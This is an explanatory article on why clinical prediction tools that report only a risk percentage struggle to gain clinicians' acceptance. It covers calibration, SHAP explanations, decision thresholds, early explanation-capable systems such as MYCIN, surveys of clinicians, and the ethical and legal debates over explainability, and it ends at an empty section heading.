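# Why clinical AI tools that report only a risk probability struggle to gain clinicians' acceptance

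## What does a tool that reports only a risk tell a clinician?

A clinical prediction model is a formula that turns facts about a patient into the probability that the patient has a disease or will suffer some later event. Hospitals install such models as clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or advice when they are making a decision. A risk-only tool shows a doctor or nurse only a probability or a score, without reasons or a recommended action. Researchers in health informatics have argued since the 1970s that clinicians are unlikely to adopt programs whose reasoning they cannot see. The evidence is mixed. Clinicians ask for reasons in surveys, but reasons often change their stated trust in a tool more than they change their decisions.

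Prediction software is now common in US hospitals. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed survey answers from 2,203 hospitals and estimated that 70% used AI in 2025 to predict inpatients' risks or health trajectories, while 41% used it to recommend treatments. The survey did not record what each tool shows clinicians, but the gap suggests that many hospitals use AI to predict risks without using it to recommend treatments.

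### From patient data to a percentage

Cowley, Farewell and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules*, describe how researchers usually build a model for a yes-or-no outcome. They collect the records of patients whose outcome they already know and fit a logistic regression, which gives each predictor (age, say, or a laboratory value) a coefficient. For a new patient, the software multiplies each predictor's value by its coefficient and adds the products to a constant, the intercept. The sum, L, is the logarithm of the odds of the outcome, or log-odds for short. A last step converts it to a probability:

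risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

Many newer models use neural networks or large collections of decision trees instead of the sum. They produce the same kind of number, but nobody can see how they work from a short table of coefficients.

*Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026), a review of deployed models, found five ways for that number to reach a clinician. A pop-up alert interrupts whoever has the record open and requires a click. A chart or dashboard displays the score for staff to look up. A worklist gathers the patients above a certain level of risk, so that a pharmacist or case manager can start with those at highest risk. The software may also link a high score to a prepared set of orders, or page particular staff. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, accounts for most of the published deployments.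 Many of these are early warning systems, which monitor hospital records and alert staff when a patient's predicted risk of deterioration or sepsis is high.

A clinician who sees a percentage on a dashboard has to judge whether it is high. An alert, by contrast, appears only when the risk passes a preset cut-off, so it suggests that the clinician should act, even if it shows only a score. Ideally, that cut-off is a decision threshold, the probability above which acting does more expected good than harm.

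### Discrimination and calibration

How much a bare percentage is worth depends on two properties of the model, neither of which appears on the screen.

Discrimination is the ability to give higher risks to patients who have the outcome than to patients who don't. The usual measure is the C-statistic. Among all possible pairs of one patient with the outcome and one without, it is the share in which the patient with the outcome had the higher predicted risk. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Because only the ranking counts, a model can score well even when its probabilities are badly wrong. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. ADNEX had a C-statistic of 0.91 in 894 women. If all its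 probabilities were divided by 100, the C-statistic would still be 0.91, but a woman who almost certainly has cancer would have a stated risk below 1%.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed frequencies. Of patients given a risk of 30%, about 30% should turn out to have the outcome. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a case where calibration mattered far more than discrimination. Researchers had tested two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, QRISK2 and NICE Framingham, on two million British patients. Their discrimination was almost identical, with C-statistics of 0.771 and 0.776, but Framingham overestimated risk. At the customary treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and Framingham would select 206. A general practitioner shown a risk of 22% could not have known from the figure alone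 whether it was an overestimate.

Even good calibration only means that predicted risks match observed frequencies across groups of patients. Only a perfect model would match them for every possible combination of patient characteristics, which the same 2019 paper dismisses as a utopian goal. Some patients will therefore be at higher risk than others who receive the same percentage, because of factors the model leaves out.

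### A worked example: nausea after surgery

Anaesthetists at the University Medical Center Utrecht worked with a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after an operation. It is small enough to compute by hand, because Kappen, van Klei and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the impact of prediction models*, printed its coefficients. Consider a woman of 40, a non-smoker who has had nausea after surgery before. She is staying in hospital for an abdominal operation under an inhaled anaesthetic. The intercept is 0.12 and each year of age takes off 0.017, so age takes off 0.68 in all. Being female adds 0.36, the history of nausea 0.60, the abdominal surgery 0.48 and the inhaled anaesthetic 0.35:

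L = 0.12 − 0.68 + 0.36 + 0.60 + 0.48 + 0.35 = 1.23

That gives a risk of about 77%. Smoking and outpatient surgery also have coefficients, both negative, but neither applies to her. A risk-only screen displays only the result, "77%".

The Utrecht team had already revised the model once for their own patients. The original had a C-statistic of 0.62 and a calibration slope of 0.57. A slope below the target of 1 means that the high predicted risks are too high and the low ones too low. The revision brought the slope to 1.00 and the C-statistic to 0.68. When a patient who stayed well was paired with one who did not, the well patient still had the higher predicted risk roughly a third of the time. If the woman in the example has lower abdominal surgery under isoflurane, the original coefficients put her risk at 86%, compared with 77% after the revision. An anaesthetist could not tell from the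 percentages alone which one to believe.

An explanation is any information shown with a prediction about why the model made it for this patient. The most common form is a list of feature contributions, which are the amounts by which each input raises or lowers the patient's predicted risk relative to a reference. Here the reference is a 50-year-old man who, like the woman, is an inpatient and doesn't smoke, but who has none of her risk factors. His log-odds are 0.12 − 0.85 = −0.73, a risk of about 32%. The difference between the two patients breaks down as follows.

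| Input | The woman | The reference man | Contribution to log-odds | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 40 | 50 | +0.17 | × 1.19 |
| Sex | Female | Male | +0.36 | × 1.43 |
| Earlier nausea after surgery, or motion sickness | Yes | No | +0.60 | × 1.82 |
| Surgery | Abdominal | Lower-risk type | +0.48 | × 1.62 |
| Anaesthetic | Inhaled | Intravenous propofol | +0.35 | × 1.42 |
| All inputs together | 77% | 32% | +1.96 | × 7.1 |

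Unlike the percentage, the table shows an anaesthetist that the patient's history contributes most to her risk. It also shows that, of the five inputs, the anaesthetic is the one the anaesthetist can most obviously control. Kappen and colleagues mention that physicians took expected opioid use into account, a risk factor that the model does not contain. An anaesthetist who sees that opioids are missing from the table knows to adjust for them.

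A table of the inputs behind a prediction can also expose a wrong one. In Utrecht, the type of operation was often recorded only as free text, which the software could not use, so the team had it estimate the type from the surgical department. An anaesthetist who sees only a risk of 77% cannot tell whether "abdominal" came from the record or from a guess. If the table lists "abdominal", the anaesthetist, who is standing next to the patient, can object if it is wrong.

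The table cannot show whether the 77% is accurate, because the original coefficients, which had the slope of 0.57, would have produced an equally neat table.

### SHAP and the limits of feature contributions

The woman's risk was easy to split up because the log-odds are a plain sum. In a model built from decision trees or a neural network, the effect of one input usually depends on the others, so there is no obvious way to divide the risk among them. Suppose a model gives a risk of 20% to a patient who neither smokes nor has diabetes, 30% to a patient with just one of these risk factors, and 60% to a patient with both. If smoking is added first, it seems to account for 10 percentage points and diabetes for 30. If diabetes is added first, it seems to account for 10 and smoking for 30.

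Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) for such cases. It uses a rule from game theory for dividing joint winnings among players. Here the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the gap between this patient's prediction and the reference. SHAP gives each input its average effect across every order in which the inputs could enter. In the invented example, smoking and diabetes each get 20 points, which together equal the gap between 20% and 60%. *Integration of Multi-Omics in AI-Based Models for Predictive Oncology*, a review from October 2026, reports that SHAP has become by far the most widely adopted attribution method in the medical literature.

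SHAP usually compares a patient with the average over a population rather than with one chosen person. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives the formula for a linear model, in which an input's contribution is its coefficient times the difference between the patient's value and the average value. If half the hospital's patients are women, being female contributes 0.36 × (1 − 0.5) = +0.18 to the log-odds in the nausea model, half the figure in the table. If one patient in five smokes, not smoking contributes +0.10, where before it contributed nothing. These contributions change even though the patient, the model and the 77% risk stay the same, so a display of contributions means little unless the clinician knows what the comparison is.

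When inputs are correlated, as medical measurements tend to be, there are also two kinds of SHAP values to choose between. *Interventional* values ignore the correlations when averaging over the inputs not yet entered, while *observational* values account for them. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) finds that the right choice depends on the question. Interventional values worked better for applicants who wanted to know why a model had made its prediction about them. With a sparse model of biological data, observational values identified more of the features that truly mattered.

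The contributions do not measure causes in either version. Smoking has a coefficient of −0.50 in the Utrecht model, so the same woman would have a lower predicted risk, about 67%, if she smoked. That coefficient reflects a pattern among past patients and does not show that taking up smoking would protect her. The +0.35 for the inhaled anaesthetic is easier to misread because the anaesthetist could act on it by using propofol instead, but evidence that this would prevent her nausea has to come from clinical trials. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, which describes a model of live births after fertility treatment, includes a similar warning. A high SHAP value for embryo quality does not show that improving the embryo would change the chance of a birth.

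### Reasons and recommendations

Even with a list of contributions, the anaesthetist still has to decide what to do about the 77%. The tool could instead add a recommendation to the number, such as how many preventive anti-nausea drugs to give. Kappen and colleagues call a display assistive when it presents the predicted probability without a recommendation, and directive when it presents a recommended action, with or without the probability. Cowley and colleagues trace the distinction to work by Reilly and Evans, and explain that the assistive format is based on the assumption that accurate predictions will by themselves lead to better decisions.

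Designers can choose separately whether a tool gives reasons and whether it gives recommendations. The nausea tool could show 77% alone, 77% with the table of contributions, or 77% with advice to give preventive drugs. It could also give the advice without reasons, which is roughly what many hospital alerts do. A risk-only tool gives neither reasons nor advice, so when clinicians ignore it, the cause may be either omission, and the remedies are different. The Utrecht group, unusually, tried its nausea model in both an assistive and a directive format.

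### Trust, reliance and sustained use

Clinicians accept a tool, in the broad sense, when they are willing to use it and take its output into account. Researchers measure acceptance in quite different ways, so a study's findings depend on what the researchers counted. Arguments about whether clinicians accept a tool often confuse these measures.

Trust is how reliable a clinician says the tool is, usually on a rating scale, while reliance is how far the clinician's decision moves towards the tool's output. A common measure of reliance is the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves their estimate after seeing the advice, divided by the gap between their first estimate and the advice. An anaesthetist who first puts the woman's risk at 37%, then sees the tool's estimate of 77% and settles on 57%, has moved 20 of the 40 percentage points, a weight of advice of 0.5.

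Hospitals want appropriate reliance, meaning that clinicians follow the tool when it is right and override it when it is wrong. If the software has inferred the wrong operation, for example, the anaesthetist should disregard the 77%. To measure appropriate reliance, a study needs to include cases in which the tool is wrong.

Sustained use means that staff still consult the tool after months of ordinary work. Amusa and colleagues list the outcomes that hospital studies report, including how often staff accept or override alerts, whether they carry out the recommended action and whether use lasts. A tool can easily do well on one outcome and poorly on another. An anaesthetist may give the nausea tool full marks on a questionnaire without changing what they prescribe. Another may think little of it but follow it because the department's protocol requires it. A hospital might also log a click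 that dismisses a pop-up as acceptance, even though the clinician neither trusted the tool nor relied on it.

### The demand for reasons in early diagnostic programs

The demand for reasons is much older than SHAP. *Biomedical Informatics for Computer-Aided Decision Support Systems* dates one of the first clinical programs, a system from Leeds for diagnosing acute abdominal pain, to 1971. In 1973, G. Anthony Gorry of MIT published an essay on a program that advised on acute kidney failure. The program made good decisions, but Gorry was still dissatisfied with it. He wrote that if experts were to use and improve such a program, "it must be able to explain the reasons for its actions" in terms a physician could follow and correct. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by the developers of MYCIN, credits the essay with greatly influencing their work.

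MYCIN was a Stanford program that used several hundred if-then rules to advise physicians on infections and antibiotics. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, shows how a physician could inspect these rules during a consultation. When the program requested a fact, such as whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, the physician could type WHY. MYCIN then printed, in English, the rule that used the fact, with the conditions already established and the conclusion that would follow. Typing HOW traced an established fact back to the rules or answers it came from. These explanations were the steps the program actually followed. A regression formula only adds up contributions, so a list of them is about the nearest equivalent.

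In 1981, Teach and Shortliffe, two members of the Stanford group, published *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, a survey in which 146 physicians rated 15 possible requirements for a computer consultation system from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The ability to explain diagnostic and treatment decisions scored highest, at 1.42, followed by access at any time and place, at 1.14. Never making an incorrect diagnosis scored −0.45, so these physicians were much more willing to accept a program that was sometimes wrong than one that could not explain its decisions. The ratings hardly differed between groups of physicians, including those with and without computing experience.

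The sample was weighted toward physicians receptive to computing. Eighty-five had signed up for a Stanford course on medical computing, and the other 61 were Stanford faculty or affiliated doctors who answered a mailing with a 41% response rate. The survey also asked about systems that diagnose and plan treatment, which do much more than report a percentage. Teach and Shortliffe nonetheless concluded that physicians would reject a system that offered advice dogmatically, even if it was impressively accurate. Their questionnaire could not test that prediction, because it asked physicians to rate statements about computer consultants and did not have them use one.

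## Why might a probability without reasons be hard to act on?

In Teach and Shortliffe's survey, physicians rated explanations far above freedom from error, but nobody asked them what they would use an explanation for. Later writers have suggested that reasons might help a clinician combine the percentage with other evidence, choose a treatment, spot a mistake or defend the decision afterwards. A bare percentage may also take too much effort to use. For several of these purposes, however, something simpler than an explanation of how the model works could be enough, such as a list of its inputs or a record of how well it has performed.

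### Combining the percentage with other evidence

Clinicians nearly always know something about a patient besides the tool's output, which leads to the following argument:

1. To adjust a risk for a new finding, a clinician must know whether the risk already takes that finding into account.
2. A bare probability does not reveal which findings went into it.
3. A clinician who has only the probability therefore cannot know how far to adjust it.

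Suppose 10% of the patients on a ward have a certain infection, so the odds that a patient has it are 1 to 9. A doctor notices a sign that is four times as common in patients with the infection as in patients without it. This likelihood ratio of 4 raises the odds to 4 to 9, a risk of 31%. The tool's data have a likelihood ratio of 6, which alone would raise the initial odds to 6 to 9, a risk of 40%.

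If the sign and the tool's data are independent among infected patients and among uninfected ones, the doctor can multiply the two ratios. The odds become 24 to 9, a risk of 73%. But if a nurse had already entered the sign in the record and the tool used it, the 6 already includes the sign, and the risk stays at 40%. The screen shows 40% in both cases. If the tool used something that tends to accompany the sign, the correct risk is usually between 40% and 73%.

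The argument holds, but a list of the inputs with this patient's values would mostly solve the problem. The doctor does not need to know how much each input contributed, because if the sign is on the list, a well-fitted model has already given it the weight that past patients' records supported. If the sign only partly overlaps with the inputs, the list is not enough, and the developers would have to measure how much the sign still raises the risk among patients with the same score.

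A probability without reasons is harder to act on when the doctor disagrees with it. Suppose the doctor thinks an infection is likely and the tool gives a risk of 5%. The doctor may have seen something the tool lacks, or may have given too much weight to one striking symptom. Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, call this the reconciliation problem and say that clinicians who cannot understand a system's reasoning cannot rationally resolve a disagreement with it. That seems too strong, because a record of how often the tool and the doctors have each been right gives the doctor some reason to favour one judgment over the other. But the record covers patients in general, and this patient may be an exception. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, describe clinicians who learn from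 an explanation that the model treated certain laboratory results as harmless. The clinicians find those results worrying, so they set the prediction aside. A list of inputs would have shown them the results but not how the results affected the prediction.

### Choosing an action

A doctor who has settled on a risk still has to decide whether to treat. Let p be the probability that the patient has the infection, B the benefit of treating a patient who has it, and H the harm of treating a patient who does not. Treatment brings an expected benefit of pB and an expected harm of (1 − p)H. It does more good than harm when

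pB > (1 − p)H, or equivalently p > H / (H + B).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%, and the doctor should treat at either 40% or 73%. If benefit and harm are equal, the threshold is 50%, and the doctor should treat at 73% but not at 40%. In that case, the decision depends on whether the tool had already used the bedside sign.

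Patients can have the same risk from different causes, and a treatment usually works on only some of those causes, so the risk alone does not determine which treatment is best. A calibrated probability and a threshold are enough to decide whether to treat when there is only one treatment to consider and everyone who has the disease benefits from it about equally, but these conditions often fail.

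Suppose two people with asthma each have a 40% risk of a serious attack in the coming year. One has stopped using a preventive inhaler, while the other uses it faithfully but lives in polluted air. A training session on inhaler use would take either of them an afternoon, so the harm, H, is 1 for both. The benefit, B, might be 9 for the first person but only 1 for the second, who has little to learn. The thresholds are then 10% and 50%, so a 40% risk justifies the session only for the first person.

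*Using Computational Methods to Improve Integrated Disease Management* (Luo, Stone and colleagues, 2021) discusses this problem in preventive programmes for asthma and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which combine education, skills training and follow-up and have few places. A model can identify the patients at highest risk, but if it gives no reasons, busy clinicians have to search the chart, which may contain many pages from several years, to find out what is wrong. Luo and colleagues cite an estimate that a person can handle at most about nine pieces of information at once, so a clinician searching for causes will probably miss some of them and the treatments they call for. They also note that practice often varies between clinicians and regions by a factor of 1.6 to 5.6, which suggests that many care plans depend on who writes them.

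Luo and colleagues offered this argument as the rationale for a planned six-year project, so it is not yet a finding. It is also stronger for some decisions than others. A manager who only has to fill places in a programme can work down a list ranked by risk, but the clinician who then has to tailor the programme to each patient needs to know the causes of that patient's risk.

A model's reasons may not identify the causes of a patient's risk, since feature contributions reflect only patterns among past patients. Luo and colleagues planned to find "modifiable" risk factors and suggest interventions for them, but they limited the study to associations, which they considered sufficient for this purpose. A clinician can still use a list of contributions to decide where in the chart to look first. To choose a treatment, the clinician needs evidence that it helps similar patients, and a tool could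 convey that evidence by recommending an action, without giving any reasons from the model.

### Catching mistakes

A tool that lists its inputs can expose gaps in the record and lets a clinician catch wrong values, such as the type of operation, which the Utrecht software sometimes had to guess. Luo and colleagues planned to test several ways of filling gaps in their data, including carrying forward the last recorded value and inserting an average. A clinician can give less weight to a prediction that uses a two-year-old lung-function result or an average for other patients, and needs only a list of inputs that marks which values are old or estimated to do so.

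An accurate measurement can also produce a misleading risk score. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* (Ibrahim and Hudson, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a 58-year-old woman comes to an emergency department lethargic and mildly confused. A triage system puts her at low risk of sepsis, so the staff see other patients first, and hours later she goes into septic shock. The system gave great weight to a fast pulse, but her beta-blockers had slowed her heart.

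A list that included her pulse would have helped only a little, because a normal pulse looks reassuring. A clinician would also need to know how much the pulse had changed the prediction. Suppose the system had given her a risk of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and the normal pulse had cut the odds to a quarter. A doctor who knew about the beta-blockers could remove that effect by multiplying the odds by four. The odds would then be 4 to 19 and the risk 17%, perhaps enough for an earlier review. This arithmetic works for a model that adds up log-odds, but not in general for a neural network.

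Reasons can also reveal a fault in the model itself. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues reported that a neural network for predicting death from pneumonia ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept more of them alive. A hospital that used the ranking to decide who needed treatment least would have endangered patients with asthma. Caruana's group preferred a more transparent model whose weight for asthma they could correct. But in this case the developers had to understand the model before anyone used it on patients, and giving clinicians an explanation at the bedside would have been a poor substitute for that check.

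### Evidence that a tool works

The philosopher Alex John London draws a different lesson from the asthma case. He argues that the network correctly predicted who would die under the usual care, and that the mistake would have been to use it for another purpose. On this view, hospitals should test a tool on the exact decision they want it for. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical AI must be explainable and found neither consensus nor a trend over time. They identify London, who set out his position in 2019, as the figurehead of the side that ranks accuracy above explanation.

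London argues that testing should be the standard for clinical software because it is a better guide than theory even for drugs and operations. Doctors prescribed lithium for decades without knowing why it steadies mood, because experience and trials showed that it did. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, but a series of clinical trials showed that the theory was false. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" because choosing a less accurate model that is easier to understand would cause deaths through missed diagnoses.

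In *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard point out that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes, which gives designers a reason to build them. On their view, accuracy is only part of what determines a tool's benefit. Suppose a tool identifies 90 of every 100 patients with sepsis, but staff act on only a third of its warnings. It leads to earlier treatment for 30 patients. A tool that identifies only 80, but whose warnings staff act on half the time, leads to earlier treatment for 40. This argument works only if reasons make clinicians act more often, and on the right patients.

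Other critics dispute the comparison with lithium. One quoted by Blackman and Veerapen argues that a doctor who prescribes lithium at least knows what went into the decision, and would hesitate if the patient were very unlike the people in the trials. Blackman and Veerapen reply that a doctor can compare a patient with the people in a model's training data in much the same way. For that, the doctor needs a validation record that describes those people, not an explanation of each prediction. Another critic in their review observes that a drug's effects carry over to new hospitals better than a model's accuracy does. A model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but in a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting produced many images that it could not grade.

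Cinà and colleagues argue that a hospital can insist on both testing and explanation rather than choosing between them. They add that explanations may help developers discard implausible models before anyone pays for a trial.

London's argument is persuasive for a tool that has passed the kind of test he recommends, a trial that measures what happens to patients, but many tools have not. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, noted that most AI-based medical devices had reached the US market by a route that does not usually require clinical trials. London also compares these tools to lithium, but a lithium trial tests a treatment, while a study of a model's accuracy shows only that its percentages are right. It does not show what a doctor should do at 40%, or whether doing it helps.

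### Explanations that may not match the model

Babic and colleagues share London's preference for trials, but their main objection is that software often cannot supply true reasons. They distinguish *interpretable* models, whose formula a person can follow, from *explainable* ones, in which a second algorithm produces explanations for a black box. Developers fit this second algorithm to the black box's predictions, but it can only approximate them, because if it matched them perfectly, nobody would need the black box. The reasons it produces are therefore rationalisations, and a doctor who reads them may gain only "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the prediction came about. A tiny change in the input, such as a few pixels of an image, can produce a quite different explanation. Hatherley and colleagues mention a study in which such methods generated reassuring explanations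 even for untrained models.

The objection applies to neural networks and large collections of trees, but not to the Utrecht nausea model, whose contributions are the terms of its formula. Using SHAP only partly resolves it. SHAP's contributions add up to the model's output, but they reduce each input's effects, including those that depend on other inputs, to a single number.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist, and colleagues raised a related doubt in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021. As Cinà and colleagues report it, Ghassemi's group accepts that explanations can help people study a model's general behaviour but doubts that they help with an individual patient, because the user usually cannot tell whether the explanation for that patient is sensible and falls back on intuition. Cinà and colleagues reply that this is mostly a problem with images. If the software highlights a kidney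 on a scan, nobody knows whether it has recognised the kidney or something else in the same place. Inputs from a health record have plain meanings, so a clinician who learns that a prediction depended mainly on body mass index and blood glucose can judge whether that makes sense. Many risk tools run on health records, and for those the reply considerably weakens Ghassemi's doubt. It does not address explanations that misstate what the model did, and Cinà and colleagues themselves recommend a simple, transparent model whenever possible.

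Hatherley and colleagues defend approximate explanations on the basis that people already rely on human experts' accounts of their own judgements, which are often inaccurate too. They argue that what matters is whether an explanation helps a user predict how the output would change if the inputs changed. Babic and colleagues suggest letting clinicians find this out more directly, by changing the inputs and running the model again. The doctor in the sepsis case could have entered a pulse of 120 and seen what happened to the model's risk estimate, without relying on an approximation.

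Ghassemi also worries that explanations make people trust a tool too much. In a 2020 talk described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, she cited an experiment in which people caught fewer obvious errors when the model was transparent than when it was a black box. She wanted doctors to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for instance because its training data included few patients like theirs. Grote, a philosopher at the University of Tübingen, thinks opacity is a problem when it keeps people from judging whether a model will work in other settings, or when it worsens decisions that clinicians and software make together. He prefers models that people can interpret from the outset.

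### Answering to patients, colleagues and courts

A clinician who acts on a prediction may later have to justify the decision. According to the argument from accountability, clinicians cannot responsibly act on predictions that nobody can explain to them, because a justification consists of reasons and "the software gave 40%" is not an adequate justification. How convincing this argument is depends on who wants the justification.

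Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, argues that doctors who cannot explain their decisions give less effective and less respectful care, even if the software is reliable. He would allow black boxes only when the patient's situation is dire or the doctor can confirm the result independently. Ibrahim and Hudson are more concerned with what happens after an injury. UK healthcare providers have a statutory duty of candour, which requires them to tell patients the truth about safety incidents. In the constructed sepsis case, the hospital could tell the woman that the system had classed her as low risk, but not why it had discounted her confusion, because the vendor refused to disclose how the model weighted its inputs. Ibrahim and Hudson accept that medicine is full of uncertainty, but they object to ignorance that somebody has designed into a product.

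Ibrahim and Hudson argue that an adequate explanation would include the main clinical features behind the output, the reasoning in medical terms, and the tool's known error rates for similar patients. Only the error rates could come from a validation record. The rest has to come from the model, so this is one of the better arguments for reporting a model's reasons, although they concede that SHAP can be unstable or unfaithful to the model. They would also require much less of a tool that predicts missed appointments than of one that decides who sees a doctor first.

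Colleagues expect reasons too. When a physician asks a surgeon to operate, the surgeon will want to hear about the patient's symptoms, which the physician can usually describe without the software. But when the tool's warning is the only cause for concern, the physician has no symptoms to describe, and this is also when an early warning would be most valuable.

Blackman and Veerapen describe a legal argument against relying on unexplained predictions. If a doctor follows one and the patient is harmed, the patient's lawyer can offer the injury as proof that the prediction was unreasonable, and the doctor has nothing with which to defend it. They deny that this undermines a doctor's due diligence. Good decisions sometimes lead to bad outcomes, so a court should examine how the doctor decided. A doctor who consults a tool does not have to agree with it, and should weigh its output together with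 everything else known about the patient. Blackman and Veerapen compare such tools to clinical guidelines, which doctors consult without giving up their own judgement, even though about half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion alone.

Comparing a risk-only tool to a clinical guideline is helpful, but it makes the tool look better than it is. A guideline states which patients it applies to and recommends an action, and a doctor can look up the evidence behind it. A risk-only tool gives a percentage without any of these. Guidelines are defensible mostly because of their published evidence and their advice, which suggests that a risk tool could become defensible in the same way, without explaining individual predictions.

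*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) analyses the question under English law, where a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what the doctor did and that opinion has a logical basis. Berz argues that superior accuracy alone cannot oblige a doctor to follow a tool. Such a duty would arise only if an institution had validated and endorsed the tool, and if doctors had enough information about the tool and its individual outputs to exercise judgement. She adds that courts may draw adverse inferences when a party withholds or fails to keep information under its control, so a vendor's or hospital's secrecy could count against it. The University of Adelaide's *Assessing what makes a reasonable decision with AI* (2024) summarises the work of Melissa McCradden and Ian Stedman, who agree that a good clinical decision must be legally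 defensible but consider it "problematic" to require an explanation for every prediction with current methods.

An explanation produced after the fact might not be much use to a court. Babic and colleagues warn that it could obscure the source of a mistake, and one legal scholar in Blackman and Veerapen's review expects expert witnesses to ask for training data, validation results and regulatory documents instead. Babic and colleagues make an exception for rationing. If software decides who gets scarce dialysis machines, they would use an interpretable model even if it were somewhat less accurate, because people who lose out are owed a fair procedure. The same reasoning should apply to Luo's preventive programmes, which also have too few places.

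### The effort of using a percentage

An experienced clinician often recognises a sick patient quickly and knows what to do without estimating any probability. To use a percentage, the clinician has to stop, consider whether it already includes what they have noticed, and compare it with a threshold they may never have worked out. People in a hurry tend to skip these steps, so clinicians will often ignore the percentage or accept it without thinking. Babic and colleagues mention difficulty in reasoning with probabilities as one of the hazards of medical AI, and physicians themselves have reported this difficulty. Ibrahim and Hudson cite a study of pathologists who, under time pressure, sometimes abandoned their own correct assessment for the software's wrong one.

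If a probability is hard to act on because clinicians must work out what to do with it, detailed explanations help little. A table showing how much each factor contributed to the risk replaces one number with several, and the clinician has to read them all and still choose a treatment. A recommended action saves much more effort because the software has already compared the risk with a treatment threshold. But that threshold reflects typical benefits and harms. For a patient who dreads a drug's side effects, the harm of treatment is greater than the designers assumed, so the threshold should be higher. A very short explanation might be worth the time it takes to read if it names something a clinician would recognise, such as falling blood pressure.

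How much a user can take in also depends on the job. In *To explain or not to explain* (2022), Amann, Vetter and colleagues examined a tool that helps emergency dispatchers identify callers' reports of cardiac arrest, where every second counts. They expected dispatchers to find the tool hard to trust without explanations, but they also expected explanations that were both valid and useful to dispatchers to be difficult to provide. They concluded that developers have to assess the need for explanations separately for each system, considering who will use the system, how quickly they must decide and how far its output determines the decision.

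## What do clinicians say they need besides the number?

Teach and Shortliffe's physicians rated an imagined computer consultant. Later researchers asked about tools that calculate a patient's risk, though some of these were also imaginary. In *Physician understanding, explainability, and trust in a hypothetical machine learning risk calculator*, Diprose and colleagues (2020) described a patient who might have a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. They showed physicians three versions of the calculator's output, one with no explanation and two with different kinds of explanation. The physicians rated how well they understood each version and how well they could explain it to the patient. The study measured trust by what physicians said they would do, which *I don't think people are ready to trust these algorithms* describes as a proxy. According to *Trading off accuracy and explainability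 in AI decision-making*, 170 physicians responded. Explainability was strongly associated with both understanding and trust, and 88% preferred explainable AI.

These associations do not show that explanations produce trust. A physician who likes such software may give it high marks on every question, and one who dislikes it may not try hard to understand it. Only about one in eight physicians who received the survey completed it. The calculator also recommended a treatment, so even the version without an explanation gave physicians more than a risk probability. The 88% did not have to give up anything to get an explanation. The citizens' juries in *Trading off accuracy and explainability* had to weigh explanations against accuracy, and they reached very different conclusions.

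Another survey, *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (2023), found that more than 87% of health professionals thought it important to know how much each feature contributed to the model's prediction. Knowing the model's uncertainty drew the most "strongly agree" answers, though the difference was not statistically significant. They cared significantly less about the mathematical principles behind the model.

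In interviews, clinicians ask for at least six things: the inputs, the main drivers of a prediction, the trend over time, evidence of validation, the threshold for concern and the next step. Only the main drivers require an explanation of how the model reached its prediction.

### What the percentage means

Some clinicians first want to know what the number represents. Ghanzouri, Amal and colleagues (2022), in *Performance and usability testing of an automated tool*, built a model that searches health records for undiagnosed peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs. Six primary care physicians and six cardiovascular specialists tried two mock dashboards while thinking aloud. The dashboards showed the patient's probability of having the disease, along with risk factors and guidelines, and recommended screening if the probability was above 50%.

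Half of the physicians found the value hard to interpret. A quarter asked at what value the model recommended screening, and a third wondered whether the number was a positive predictive value or some other measure of certainty.

Positive predictive value, predicted probability and certainty are different quantities. Suppose 100 patients score above 50% and 70 of them have the disease. The positive predictive value is 70%, which describes the group as a whole. The predicted probability applies to an individual patient, and might be 55% for one member of the group and 95% for another. A model might also give a risk of 20% both to a patient who resembles thousands in its training data and to one who resembles none of them. The second estimate is less certain, but the screen shows 20% for both patients.

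A sentence defining the number might clear up confusion about what it means, but a list of feature contributions would not. One physician in the study distrusted the model because it was unclear how patient factors influenced it, yet suggested that information about the decision threshold could address the problem. Clinicians who complain that a tool is opaque may therefore be satisfied by something other than an explanation of how it reached its prediction.

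### Inputs and main drivers

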